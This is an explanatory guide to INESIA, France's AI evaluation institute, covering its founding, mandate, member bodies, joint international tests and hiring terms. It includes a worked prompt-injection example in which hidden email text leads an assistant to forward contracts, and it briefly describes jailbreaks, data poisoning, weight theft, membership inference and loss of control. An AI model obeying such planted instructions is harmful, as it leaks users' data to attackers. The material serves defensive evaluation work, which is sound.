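# Working for INESIA, France's institute for AI evaluation and security

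## What is INESIA, and what was it created to do?

INESIA (Institut national pour l'évaluation et la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle) is France's national institute for AI evaluation and security. It groups four older public bodies: ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency; Inria, the national research institute for digital science and technology; LNE, the national metrology and testing laboratory; and PEReN, a state team of data scientists and engineers that gives technical support to regulators of digital platforms. Two central government offices steer the group, the SGDSN (the prime minister's secretariat-general for defence and national security) and the DGE (the economy ministry's directorate-general for enterprise). INESIA is not a legal entity, so it cannot hire anyone, and people who work on its projects are employed by one of these organisations.

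INESIA is France's version of an AI safety institute, a state-backed body that tests advanced AI systems and studies their risks. Until late 2023, governments mostly depended on what developers chose to publish about their own models. An institute gives the state technical staff who can run evaluations, which use a stated test method to measure what an AI system can do, how reliably it does it and what harm it could cause. A typical evaluation tests how far a model can help someone with little training break into a computer network. Most of these institutes advise and publish but cannot fine a company or order a model off the market, and they usually need a developer's agreement to test a model before its release.

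### Origins and founding date

France was a little late in setting up an institute for AI evaluation. The think tank Institut Montaigne had recommended something similar in an April 2023 paper, and the United Kingdom, the United States and Singapore all announced institutes at the end of that year. *Pour une Autorité française de l’IA*, a later paper from the think tank, pointed this out and called on the state to set up an evaluation centre in 2024, as a first step towards a French AI authority. The authority would mainly assess the performance and risks of the most advanced systems and help AI companies manage those risks.

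In a March 2024 report, the government's AI commission, an expert group that the prime minister had appointed the previous autumn, also called for a national capacity to evaluate AI. Two months later France signed the Seoul Declaration at that year's international AI summit. The signatories backed efforts to create or expand safety institutes, research programmes or "other relevant institutions", wording loose enough that a country could honour it without founding an agency. *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* (Campus France, 2025), which relays the economy ministry's announcement, presents INESIA as following from the priorities agreed in Seoul.

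The best founding date for INESIA is 31 January 2025. According to LNE (2025), Clara Chappaz, then the minister responsible for AI and digital affairs, officially inaugurated the institute that day. Indiplomacy, drawing on the French foreign ministry, gives the same date for her announcement. Many accounts give February instead, probably because France hosted an AI summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February. Campus France wrote on 10 February that the government had announced the institute just as the summit week opened, which was on 6 February. The government did not set up a new legal entity, so no incorporation date can settle the question.

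*Faire de la France une puissance de l'IA* (2025), by the interministerial committee on AI, called INESIA "une première en Europe", a first in Europe. The British institute was by then more than a year old, so INESIA could at most be the first in the European Union.

### The mandate

The economy ministry gave INESIA three tasks: to analyse risks to national security, to support the regulation of AI, and to evaluate the performance and reliability of AI models. LNE lists nearly the same tasks, but replaces the analysis of national security risks with "securing advanced models". Analysis can end in a confidential note to ministers, whereas securing a model means making it harder to steal, manipulate or misuse, which the state normally can't do without the developer's cooperation.

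All three tasks rest on an economic argument. According to Campus France, the ministry reasoned that France needs tools to guarantee the security of AI if it wants to support the technology's development and set a framework for its use in sensitive sectors such as medicine, education and industry. Chappaz argued similarly at the launch that people will use AI with confidence if the state helps them understand the models. INESIA's founders therefore saw evaluation largely as a condition for adoption, and little in the launch material suggests that they expected it to slow AI's development or use.

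The word *sécurité* in the institute's name confuses English speakers. English separates safety (protection against accidents and failures) from security (protection against hostile acts). French also has two nouns, *sûreté* and *sécurité*, but their meanings differ by field. In aviation, *sécurité* means accident prevention and *sûreté* means protection against attack, while French nuclear law uses *sûreté* for accident prevention and *sécurité* as a broader term that also covers malicious acts. AI has no settled usage. Institut Montaigne translates "AI safety institutes" as *Instituts de Sûreté de l'IA*, but the French presidency used *sécurité* for both safety and security in a bilingual declaration published in November 2026. Its English title is Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and its French title is Élysée's *Appel de Paris pour la sécurité de l'intelligence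 artificielle* (2026). The name INESIA can therefore cover safety in the English sense, though French civil servants will still tend to think of security first, especially when the SGDSN is in charge.

Many researchers in the field care whether the mandate includes misalignment (an AI system pursuing aims that its developers did not intend) and loss of control (people no longer being able to correct or stop a system). Neither the ministry's list nor LNE's mentions them, but both are broad enough to include them. An AI agent that its operators could no longer stop, for example inside a power company's network, would be a national security risk by any definition. Loss of control is also relevant to supporting regulation, because the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI includes it among the risks that developers of the most capable models should assess, and regulators will need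 people who know how to test for it.

French official language has also moved closer to these concerns. The Paris Call builds on efforts including a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", and its supporters commit to a common framework for evaluating such models and managing their risks. However, that is a diplomatic text and does not change INESIA's tasks. The mandate seems to allow work on misalignment without committing INESIA to it. Whether that work happens depends on the steering offices and on the existing expertise of staff at the four bodies, which tends to be in cybersecurity, measurement and the study of platforms.

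### Who steers, and who does the work

The SGDSN is a coordinating office. In the foreword to its 2024 activity report, its head describes leading work between ministries as more than ever at the core of its missions. The office is also the secretariat of the defence council, the restricted meeting in which the president settles defence and security matters with a few ministers. On 14 October 2026, Emmanuel Macron devoted a whole session of that council to AI, as Loupia (2026) reported in *Emmanuel Macron place l’IA au rang du nucléaire et de l’espace*. An INESIA finding that bears on national security can therefore reach the president through few intermediaries.

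The DGE's first concern is industry, whereas the SGDSN, INESIA's other supervisor, is concerned first with threats. In a review of its year, the DGE (2025) put competitiveness, sovereignty, innovation and reindustrialisation at the centre of its work. Its job is to help French companies grow, including AI companies.

The four member bodies carry out the technical work, and their legal positions differ:

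- ANSSI is a government department with a nationwide remit (a *service à compétence nationale*) inside the SGDSN, and legally it is part of the state. It protects government and critical networks, responds to major cyberattacks and sets security standards, among them SecNumCloud, the French security label for cloud services.
- Inria is a public research establishment with its own legal personality, board and budget. Its teams do research in computer science and applied mathematics, and the government has also made it the agency that runs national research programmes in the digital field.
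- LNE is a public establishment of an industrial and commercial kind, which means that it is a separate legal person and sells services to clients. It maintains measurement standards and tests and certifies products, and it counts more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems over more than 15 years, in language processing, image processing and robotics.
- PEReN is a small government department with a nationwide remit and no legal personality apart from the state; the DGE handles its administration and finances. It writes software and analyses data for the authorities that regulate digital platforms.

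The steering offices therefore have more control over some members than others. The SGDSN is ANSSI's parent organisation and can set its priorities directly, and the DGE has administrative authority over PEReN. Inria and LNE have their own boards and multi-year commitments, so the steering offices have to persuade or pay them.

### What "no new legal structure" means in practice

Campus France, relaying the ministry, says the government brought the four bodies together without creating a new legal structure. Most of what is unusual about INESIA follows from this arrangement.

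Take money first. An organisation without legal personality cannot hold a budget, sign a contract or receive a grant, so whatever the state spends on INESIA passes through the accounts of other organisations. LNE mentions support from France 2030, the state's large investment plan, without giving an amount. No public source found by December 2026 gives a budget or a headcount for INESIA as such. The figures that do exist belong to its neighbours, and it would be a mistake to read them as INESIA's:

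| Sum | What it pays for | Date |
|---|---|---|
| €318 million (up €23 million) | The SGDSN's credits, which also fund ANSSI | 2026 budget |
| €13.5 million | Inria's research programme on AI evaluation | September 2026 |

The first figure comes from a Sénat summary of the 2026 budget. It amounts to a rise of about 8 per cent, in a year when the government prioritised cybersecurity, protection against foreign digital interference and support for the intelligence services. The second comes from LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA* (2026). Inria, as programme agency, runs that programme under France 2030. Its subject, the safety and reliability of increasingly complex AI systems, overlaps heavily with INESIA's, and a researcher may well end up doing INESIA-related work with Inria funding.

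Staffing works the same way. Each body recruits under its own rules, and a manager at ANSSI who lends an engineer to an INESIA project has one fewer for other work.

INESIA has no powers of its own. No law entitles it to demand a model from a developer or to enter a company's premises. Where a member body has legal powers, they come from its own statutes and serve its own purposes. For example, a 2021 law lets PEReN collect publicly accessible data from platforms for certain research, but it does not give PEReN access to the inside of a language model.

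Independence is INESIA's weakest point. France has a legal form for bodies that ministers should not direct, the independent administrative authority, which it uses for the data protection regulator, the CNIL. INESIA has much less independence, since it sits under an office that answers to the prime minister and a directorate that promotes French industry, the DGE. If an evaluation embarrassed a leading French AI company, the DGE would have reasons to want it softened, and no rule specific to INESIA would prevent this. There is no public evidence that this has happened. The professional norms of Inria's researchers and LNE's metrologists help, as does their institutional distance, though that distance is limited and LNE also earns money from companies whose products it tests.

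### Is a coordinating body too weak?

Critics of this model argue that a body which only coordinates, with no means of its own, will always come second to its members' ordinary work. The evaluation centre in Institut Montaigne's plan would instead have led to an authority with evaluation as its main mission, whereas none of INESIA's four members has evaluating advanced AI as its main mission.

Some evidence supports the worry. La Lettre's *L'Anssi cherche un prestataire pour expertiser sa méthode* (2026) described ANSSI in August 2026 as in heavy demand to assess products and systems that contain AI. The agency had put out a tender for an outside check of its approach to future evaluations, which is good practice for a new method. But its staff face demands from all sides, and INESIA has no publicly known reserved share of their time. The date of INESIA's first publication also supports the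 worry. According to Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026), the institute published its first work on 7 December 2026, more than 22 months after the inauguration. The delay reflects output under INESIA's own name more than activity, since France was already supplying data for joint international tests around the time of the launch.

The government's case for making INESIA a grouping of existing bodies is that the expertise already existed and needed bringing together. LNE's record is the best support for this. A new agency would have had to build comparable experience from nothing or recruit from the bodies that had it, while competing with AI companies that pay far more than the state. A grouping could also start at once, without a law, and take France's seat in the International Network, the group of national institutes, within days of the Paris summit.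 These are good reasons to start with a grouping but less convincing reasons to keep one, because the volume of testing grows with every new generation of models and borrowed staff time does not.

INESIA is also hard to audit because its resources are scattered. The Cour des comptes, France's public audit court, found in a report available on Vie publique that the 2023–2025 phase of the national AI strategy, in which the state invested €1.1 billion, began without a prior evaluation. It also found that progress on defence and security in the earlier phase was less clear than in other areas. These findings concern the strategy as a whole. To assess INESIA in the same way, an auditor would have to piece together its costs from the accounts of several organisations. Parliament can question the offices that steer INESIA. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 71* (2026) records one such hearing,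 in May 2026, at which the defence committee questioned the SGDSN's director for international, strategic and technological affairs as part of a series on hybrid warfare.

### INESIA and the AI Act

INESIA's tasks include "support for regulation", which means supplying test methods and technical advice to those who enforce the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation that sets duties for the makers and users of AI systems. INESIA does not enforce the Act itself. The European Commission, through its AI Office, supervises the developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. National authorities supervise most other systems, such as an AI tool that sorts job applications, and can demand documents, order corrections and impose fines. INESIA could not be such an authority in its present form, because it is not a legally constituted body and so cannot impose fines.

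Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities. The French government published its proposed scheme that September, a month late. The scheme divides the work among existing regulators by sector, with the DGCCRF, the consumer protection and anti-fraud directorate, as coordinator and single point of contact. The DGE handles strategic coordination. ANSSI and PEReN, which are half of INESIA's members, provide shared technical expertise to the regulators. They have this role separately from INESIA, so a regulator handling a case could later use a test designed for INESIA.

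Parliament must pass an act to give the authorities their powers under the scheme. No public record found by December 2026 shows that it has done so, so it is worth checking the bill's progress in the parliamentary files before relying on any list of French authorities. A delay would not be unusual. Loupia noted in October 2026 that the Assemblée nationale had still not debated in full session the cybersecurity bill that implements another European law, almost two years after the EU's deadline.

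## What technical work does INESIA do, in France and with other institutes?

INESIA's first publication, on 7 December 2026, should be the best guide to its work, but a search that month did not find it, so it is unclear which models INESIA tested, if any, and how. An AFP dispatch carried by Boursorama on the day of the publication presented the institute's expertise as France's way of having influence in AI safety while the country trails far behind the United States and China in building models. For now, an applicant can learn more from what the four member bodies have done under their own names and from the tests France has run with other institutes.

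### ANSSI: attacking systems that contain AI

All four members contributed to *Développer la confiance dans l’IA à travers une approche par les risques* (2025), an analysis of the cyber risks of AI systems. The CNIL and AMIAD, the defence ministry's AI agency, also took part. ANSSI led the work and presented the document on 7 February 2025, just before the Paris summit. According to ANSSI, 19 foreign partners co-signed it. They included Germany's and Canada's cybersecurity agencies.

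This kind of analysis looks at the whole system around a model. For example, an assistant might be able to read an employee's email and send messages. An attacker could then email the employee and hide in the text an instruction to forward the latest contracts to a particular address. If the model obeys, the attacker gets the contracts without breaking into the network. An analyst therefore has to work out which inputs an outsider can control, which tools the model can use, and what harm the two together allow. The remedy may lie outside the model, since requiring approval before the assistant sends messages would block this attack even if the model remained easy to fool.

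ANSSI's 2024 security guide for generative AI sorts attacks by what the attacker does. Manipulation means giving a model in use inputs that make it misbehave, as in the email example. Infection means tampering with the model or its data during training, for example to plant a hidden trigger. Exfiltration means stealing information such as the training data or the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.

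Part of the job is following what attackers do. CERT-FR (2026), the government's incident response centre within ANSSI, reviewed both the threats that generative AI poses and the threats to it. It noted that defenders and attackers use the same language models, and that practices change fast enough to require regular reassessment. Some of this work is urgent. ANSSI issued an opinion on AI-enabled advances in mathematics within days of the publications that prompted it, because encryption relies on certain mathematical problems being too hard to solve in practice. Staff there have to judge whether a new result makes any of those problems easier.

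ANSSI also runs exercises, including one on AI and cybersecurity for the Paris summit, held at Campus Cyber, a site near Paris that security companies and public bodies share (ANSSI, 2025). The exercise produced 11 guiding questions. The agency said it wanted closer cooperation between AI specialists and security specialists, who often have little experience of each other's methods.

Testing products is the least settled part of ANSSI's work. The agency has an established procedure for ordinary security products, in which a licensed laboratory tries to break a given version and ANSSI decides whether to certify it. AI fits this procedure badly because the same input can produce different outputs, a supplier can replace the model without touching the rest of the product, and a few weeks of failed attacks prove little when the number of possible inputs is practically unlimited. In August 2026,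 ANSSI issued a tender for an outside check of its approach, which La Lettre linked to a working group called Sepia. The tender suggests that the agency is still working out its method, so a new recruit could have some influence on it.

### LNE: turning behaviour into a number

LNE approaches AI as a measurement laboratory. In the fields where it has a long record, the basic procedure is fairly stable. The evaluators define the task, collect test data that the developer has not seen, have people record the correct answers, run the system and compute a score.

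Speech recognition gives the simplest case. The usual score is the word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Here S is the number of words the system got wrong, D the number it left out, I the number it added, and N the number of words in the correct transcript. A system that gets 50 words wrong, omits 20 and adds 30 in a 1,000-word recording has an error rate of 10 per cent. Most of the work goes into producing the correct transcript. Annotators have to agree on whether a hesitation counts as a word and what to do when two people speak at once, because different rules give different scores for the same system.

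The ROSE challenge, which began in 2018, applied the same approach to agricultural robots. Four teams built robots to remove weeds growing within crop rows, and LNE evaluated the robots with the public agricultural research institute now called INRAE. A robot can fail because it mistakes a bean plant for a weed, or because it recognises the weed but misses it with the tool. The evaluators had to assess recognition and physical action separately, because a team could not have worked out what to repair from a single score for cleared weeds.

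Language models are harder to measure, because a question can have many acceptable answers and there is no agreed unit of harm. Evaluators also have to state how much chance could have changed a score. If a model refuses a proportion p of n independent harmful requests, the standard error of that proportion is approximately √(p(1 − p)/n). For 90 refusals out of 100, the standard error is 3 percentage points and the 95 per cent margin is about 6 points either way, so another model that refuses 93 may be no safer.

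### PEReN: tools that a regulator can use

PEReN's most relevant public project is PANAME, an effort to build a software library that tests whether an AI model reveals personal data from its training set. The CNIL launched it in June 2025 with PEReN, ANSSI and IPoP, a privacy research project that Inria leads. The partners planned to spend 18 months on the library, and PEReN is responsible for most of the development.

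The legal question behind the project is whether data protection law applies to a model trained on personal data. European data protection authorities concluded in December 2024 that such a model is not automatically anonymous. If someone can extract information about individuals from it, the law may apply to the model itself, and a company that claims it doesn't needs evidence.

One common test is a membership inference attack, in which the tester tries to find out whether a particular record was in the training data. The steps are roughly these:

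1. The tester takes some records that were in the training data and similar ones that were not.
2. For each record, the tester measures the model's loss, which is low when the model predicts the text well.
3. The tester sets a threshold and guesses that every record with a loss below it was in the training data.
4. The tester compares the share of training records that this rule catches with the share of other records that it wrongly flags.

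If the rule catches 60 per cent of the training records and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the comparison records, the model leaks information about who was in its data. If both figures are 10 per cent, this attack has not detected a leak, though a better one might. The result depends heavily on the choice of comparison records. If they are newer than the training records, for example, the test may only detect that the model's training data does not cover recent events.

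Researchers have published many attacks of this kind, often with code that works on one model and one dataset. A regulator needs a tool that its own staff can run on a company's model and defend if the company objects. Turning published attacks into such tools is typical PEReN work, and it takes more software engineering than research.

### Inria: methods that do not exist yet

Inria's research is less applied. For example, the SAIF project, part of France's national AI research programme, applies formal methods to machine learning. Formal methods are techniques for proving that a program has a property, whereas a test can only check a sample of cases.

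Suppose a network f classifies an image x. A researcher may want to prove that no small change to the image alters the result:

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε, class(f(x′)) = class(f(x))

The condition on the left covers every image in which no pixel differs from the original by more than ε, which is far too many images to test one by one. One technique represents each pixel as a range of values and calculates, layer by layer, the range that each part of the network could produce. If the correct class's range of scores lies entirely above those of all the other classes, the proof is complete. If it overlaps with another, the result is inconclusive, because the calculated ranges may be wider than the true ones.

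Such proofs are valuable for a small network in an aircraft or a train, but much less useful for a large language model, partly because of its size and partly because nobody can write "gives no dangerous advice" as a formula. Evaluators of the most advanced models still depend on tests, and much research remains to be done on what they can conclude from a test result.

Inria presents its €13.5 million programme on AI evaluation as a scientific roadmap. LaLIST's notice does not give the research questions, partners, duration or timetable for calls. Applicants could check Inria's own announcement of 22 September 2026 for these details, since the calls would determine whether the money pays for new posts or mainly supports existing teams.

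### The International Network

Most of France's foreign partners belong to the International Network, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. The new name omits "safety", a word the American institute had dropped from its own name six months earlier. It reflects a narrower common ground, since governments that disagree about how to regulate AI can still agree on how to measure it.

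In February 2026 the network issued a statement called "International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations". The network's joint tests show why some questions remain open.

The second of these tests, from early 2025, checked whether models are as safe in other languages as in English. Singapore's institute led it, and France took part with Australia, Canada, the European Union, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The participants tested Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, and Google's Gemma 2, both of which have weights anyone can download. They used ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. More than 6,000 newly translated prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards. Another language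 model and human annotators each judged the answers.

How well the safeguards worked depended on the language and the type of harm. The participants also found that the automatic judge's reliability varied, so a model that seems less safe in Telugu may really be less safe, or the judge may be worse at reading Telugu. Translation causes a similar problem. A literal translation of a request about an American tax fraud may make little sense to a Kenyan reader, and a vague answer to it is not evidence that the model would refuse a realistic Kenyan version. The participants concluded that such tests need prompts adapted to the local culture, clearer instructions for annotators and more thorough checks on the automatic judge.

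Sample size adds to the uncertainty. If the prompts were spread evenly, there were about 600 per language and about 120 per type of harm within each language. At a refusal rate of 85 per cent, the margin of error on 120 prompts is more than 6 percentage points either way. Small gaps between two languages on one type of harm are therefore weak evidence.

The third exercise, in July 2025, moved on to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. France took part again. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the United Kingdom led the cybersecurity work. The participants used tasks from public benchmarks and focused more on how to run such tests than on ranking the models.

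Two competent teams can easily report different results when they test the same model as an agent. One reason is that they may allow it different numbers of attempts. If an agent has a probability p of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. An agent with a 20 per cent chance of success on one attempt therefore has a 67 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in five. Both figures are correct, but a minister who saw only one could draw the wrong conclusion. Results also depend on the agent's tools, its instructions and the limit on the length of a run. If a team gives the agent a faulty tool, it may report the resulting failures as a limit of the model unless someone reads the record of what the agent did.

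Telecompaper's *Germany and France deepen partnership on AI safety and security* describes an agreement, signed at a Franco-German Council of Ministers, under which INESIA and Germany's new institute, DE-AISI, will cooperate with the two countries' ministries. No joint test results were publicly known by December 2026.

### The skills this work calls for

Most of these projects need people who can build and run tests. That requires solid programming, usually in Python, and enough experience with language models to notice when a result comes from a bug. Statistics matters more than one would guess from the job titles in this field, since many disputes over results concern sample size, the number of attempts or the choice of comparison data.

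Beyond that, the members need people with different skills. ANSSI's projects suit someone who thinks like an attacker and knows how real networks work. LNE's require patience with protocols and annotation, and PANAME needs engineers who can write code that others will maintain. Inria's work on formal methods requires research training in mathematics or computer science. The multilingual tests need people who know French well enough to judge whether a French answer is harmful or merely clumsy, and the network's joint work requires good English.

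Researchers who specialise in misalignment will find less work that matches their background. None of the projects described here is designed to test whether a model pursues aims of its own or behaves differently when it detects a test. The agent exercises come closest, because they require the same infrastructure as such tests and the same close reading of what a model did at each step.

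## Who hires for INESIA's work, and on what terms?

INESIA cannot employ anyone, so candidates sign with a member body or a steering office. No public advertisement found by December 2026 has INESIA as the employer, and only one mentions it: Inria's *Research engineer in AI security for specifying and implementing regulatory compliance tests*, published on 13 September 2025 for a job in Lyon. There may have been others, since job sites delete old advertisements and the French state fills many posts by moving its own staff. Searching for "INESIA" will miss nearly every relevant post, so it is better to search by employer and by subject, with words such as *évaluation*, *audit* and *sécurité de l'IA*.

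### Civil servants, contract agents and private-law employees

Permanent civil servants (*fonctionnaires*) and contract agents (*contractuels*) both work at ANSSI, PEReN, Inria and the two steering offices, often in identical jobs. LNE is an industrial and commercial establishment, so it employs nearly all its staff under private law.

| | Civil servant | State contract agent | Private-law employee |
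|---|---|---|---|
| Way in | Usually a competitive examination | Application and interview | Application and interview |
| If the post disappears | Keeps the grade and moves to another post | The employer must look for another post, but can dismiss if there is none | The employer can dismiss under the labour code |
| Pay | National scale plus bonuses | Agreed at hiring, often by reference to a pay table | Agreed at hiring, within the employer's collective rules |

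A contract agent's job security depends mostly on the length of the contract. For a lasting need, a fixed-term contract can run for up to three years and be renewed up to a total of six. Once someone has spent six years in posts of the same category, any further contract must be permanent, but the employer doesn't have to offer one, so the job may end there. Candidates should also ask whether the contract is a *contrat de projet*, which ends with a specific project and does not lead to a permanent post.

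AMIAD, the defence ministry's AI agency, is not a member of INESIA, but its *Expert sécurité de l'IA F/H* post came with a typical state contract. The job began in July 2025 on a renewable three-year contract. Pay followed the DINUM grid, the state digital directorate's table of salary ranges by job and experience. Candidates can look up the range before the interview, but their place within it is negotiated. The state can also offer a permanent contract from the first day. The Ministère des Armées' *Ingénieur en intelligence artificielle*, starting on 27 July 2026, was a permanent post on the same grid for someone with at most five years' experience.

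The starting salary is worth negotiating because a contract agent gets no automatic yearly rise, and the rules only require the employer to review pay at least every three years.

### The employers

No public advertisement for the coordination team at the SGDSN and the DGE was available by December 2026. The closest comparison is the SGDSN's *Chargé(e) de mission transformation numérique H/F*, a post in its department for classified government information systems, with a deadline of 31 December 2024. It offered a three-year contract and was open to civil servants and contract agents. *Chargé de mission*, roughly a policy or project officer, is the title to look for on the job portal of the prime minister's services. The DGE uses the economy ministry's portal.

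PEReN's posts also appear on the economy ministry's portal, with the DGE as employer, so a reader who skips the DGE's listings will miss them. PEReN's *Directeur (trice) de Projets* (2025), published on 4 February, advertised a post running the team's research. It required a doctorate, substantial research experience and a record of supervising students. The recruit would co-supervise theses, help choose projects and lead teams of two to four people, for example to reproduce and extend published work on evaluating AI models. The listing described the post as *susceptible d'être vacant*, "likely to become vacant". Candidates who see this phrase may want to ask whether the current holder is leaving.

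A less senior job is more typical. PEReN's *CHEF(FE) DE PROJET* (2025), published on 30 April, advertised a 36-month contract for a data scientist with at least two years' experience. The work ranged from testing generative models to checking technical arguments that platforms and lobbyists put to the government. PEReN also advertised that month for a front-end developer with a master's degree. It accepted applications only through the portal and cited "Art 322-2.2°" of the civil service code as the legal basis, apparently a mistake for article L. 332-2. That article lets the state hire contract agents when it needs specialised or new technical skills, a description that fits AI evaluation. None of these three advertisements gives a salary.

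Of the employers, only ANSSI has set out its selection steps in some detail. Its *Data Scientist F/H*, for a post starting in September 2024, was open to civil servants, contract agents and military personnel with a master's-level degree. ANSSI would interview shortlisted candidates by telephone or in person, might then set technical tests, and would put the recruit through security clearance. The job was to design algorithms that detect intrusions from computers' event logs, which meant using machine learning for security, not testing AI models. The experience required was unclear, since the post was classed as junior, for people with one to five years, but the profile preferred at least three. Pay was "to be defined" according to experience, as it was in ANSSI's *Ingénieur de recherche en conception sécurisée sur base RISC-V*, a 2024 research post on the security of electronic components.

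Some ANSSI jobs include research. According to ANSSI's *Les enjeux de la recherche*, staff in the laboratories of its scientific and technical division publish papers, supervise interns and doctoral students, and sometimes do a doctorate themselves. One engineer began a thesis in July 2022, supervised by two Inria researchers, on a protocol used in electricity and water networks. The engineer found five attacks, and the body responsible for the protocol then fixed them. ANSSI had its own recruitment site in 2024, but by November 2026 its "join us" link led to Welcome to the Jungle, a private job site.

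New posts at ANSSI may be scarce. La Lettre's *Cyber : le compte-gouttes des créations de postes* (2026) reported on 3 December that the government was struggling to strengthen the state's cyber services, despite a new cyber plan and a series of serious intrusions that year. In the part of the 2026 budget that includes the SGDSN, the Sénat put the staff ceiling at 1,337 full-time equivalents, up from 1,295. The increase of 42 has to cover all needs, including incident response as well as AI evaluation. Departures also create openings, which the ceiling does not count.

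Inria has the widest choice for researchers. Its permanent research scientists enter through a yearly competition, while doctoral students, postdocs and most project engineers have fixed-term contracts. Three recent posts come close to INESIA's subject:

- Inria's *Autotelic Exploration for Automatic Evaluation of Large Generative AI Models*, a call listed for 2026, is for a three-year doctorate in Bordeaux on the automatic discovery of models' capabilities and weaknesses. It gives pay of about €2,100 a month gross, or €1,750 net. The national minimum for such contracts has been €2,300 gross since January 2026, so the figure looks out of date.
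- Inria's *Post-Doctoral Research Visit F/M From AI audits to AI security* (2026) is a 12-month post in Rennes that requires a doctorate. A job site gives Inria's pay as €33,000, presumably gross and per year, but wrongly labels the contract permanent.
- A doctoral post that Inria advertised in Rennes in September 2025 concerned both the legal auditing of deployed AI models and attacks on them. It required a master's-level degree.

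The evaluation programme that LaLIST reported on could fund more posts of this kind. Candidates should contact the supervisor before applying, since the supervisor usually decides in practice who is hired and can explain whether and how the project connects with INESIA.

At LNE the work is closest to a testing business. An undated LNE advertisement for an engineer to evaluate robots and embedded AI describes a team of about 15 engineers and PhDs, plus postdocs, doctoral students and interns. The engineer would design and run tests, write articles and help prepare quotes for clients. The copy on a job site doesn't give the contract type or salary. LNE's *Ingénieur R&D en analyse de biomolécules par spectrométrie de masse (CDI)* (2024) is for a permanent post, but in medical measurement, so it is weak evidence that LNE's AI jobs are permanent too.

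### A worked example: NoLeFa-84

Inria coordinates NoLeFa-84, a European project to prototype a facility that would run tests and give technical support to the authorities enforcing the AI Act. The number refers to article 84 of the Act, on testing support structures. In September 2025, Inria sought a research engineer, mainly to help write technical standards in the European committee for AI standardisation and to build tools that check whether a system meets those standards.

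The two tasks depend on each other. Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attacks, but doesn't specify how well. Suppose a company has a filter that detects inputs designed to fool its model. The standard might set the percentage of attacks that the filter must catch, and someone then has to write the test to measure it. A regulator can't use a threshold that nobody can measure, so it helps if the same person works on both.

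The project's technical coordinator and Antoine Boutet, an AI security researcher at Inria, would jointly supervise the engineer. The engineer would also work with the project's partners (another public body, three small companies and an association of research laboratories) and take part in PANAME, the privacy-testing project whose partners include PEReN and ANSSI. The engineer would therefore meet people from at least three of INESIA's four members.

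Inria required a PhD in AI security, advanced knowledge of at least two of three types of attack (adversarial inputs, poisoning of data or models, and attacks on confidentiality), and English good enough to defend a technical position in a meeting. The contract was for 12 months and renewable, with pay from €2,692. The advertisement doesn't specify the pay period or whether the sum is before deductions. If it is gross monthly pay, as is usual in French public research, it comes to about €32,300 a year, close to the pay for the Rennes postdoc. Leave was seven weeks plus ten days, and remote work was possible after six months.

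Inria wrote that "opportunities can be envisioned" for a new contract at INESIA on similar work. This expresses interest but commits nobody, and it gives no date, length, salary or place. The contract would have to come from Inria or another legal employer. The statement does show that Inria saw the two activities as continuous and was thinking in 2025 about staff for INESIA. A candidate with such an offer should ask who would sign the second contract, whether its funding exists yet, and whether time on the first would count towards the six years.

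### Nationality, clearance and language

Nationality rules depend on employment status. Permanent civil service posts are open to French citizens and nationals of other EU countries, except for posts tied to national sovereignty or the exercise of public authority, which only French citizens can hold. Inria's competitions for research scientists are open to all nationalities. Contract agents can be of any nationality if they have the right to work in France, except for sovereignty posts. As a private-law employer, LNE mainly needs to check that candidates have the right to work.

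The exception can apply even to ordinary technical jobs. In its 2026 advertisement *Ingénieure / ingénieur IA au service de l’intelligence artificielle*, the CNIL reserved a permanent AI engineering post for French nationals on grounds of sovereignty. ANSSI's data scientist post and PEReN's 2025 posts had no stated nationality condition, but a foreign candidate should ask before applying.

Security clearance is a separate barrier, and at ANSSI probably the bigger one. The employer starts the procedure, so candidates cannot get clearance in advance. The candidate fills in a detailed form about family, past addresses and links abroad, the security services investigate, and an authority decides. A foreign passport makes clearance much harder to get, and only French nationals may see documents marked *Spécial France*. ANSSI does not say how long the process usually takes, but several months is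 common, and long stays or close family abroad can lengthen it. PEReN did not mention clearance in its 2025 job advertisements.

Some Inria teams work in restricted-access laboratories (*zones à régime restrictif*), which France uses to protect sensitive research from foreign interference. Anyone appointed to work in one needs a favourable opinion from the ministry, and a refusal cancels the appointment. The check is lighter than security clearance and applies even where nothing is classified. Candidates from outside the EU should ask about it early, because residence permits are processed on a separate timetable.

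French matters less at Inria than elsewhere. The NoLeFa-84 post required English and did not mention French, and the working language of the Bordeaux doctorate is English. PEReN listed English as the required language for its research lead, but it advertised the job in French and wanted someone who could explain technical ideas to a wide audience, which in a French ministry means explaining them in French. Work for the steering offices, ANSSI or PEReN requires French good enough to draft a note that a senior official can use without rewriting it. French is also hard to avoid at LNE because it has French clients.

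Staff can publish at all four member bodies, within different limits. PEReN's research lead was expected to publish results in established journals and conferences. ANSSI's laboratories publish papers and some open-source software, but staff cannot publish classified findings, and they normally keep a newly discovered flaw private until it has been fixed. LNE may have to keep a commercial test confidential under the client's contract. Civil servants and contract agents also have a general duty of discretion, so they need permission to release internal information even when it isn't classified. Candidates can ask at the interview who approves papers and how long approval takes.

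A state agent who wants to leave for a company must tell the administration, which checks whether the new job conflicts with the agent's work over the previous three years. Someone who has advised a ministry on a developer's model might not be free to join that developer immediately.

### Where to start

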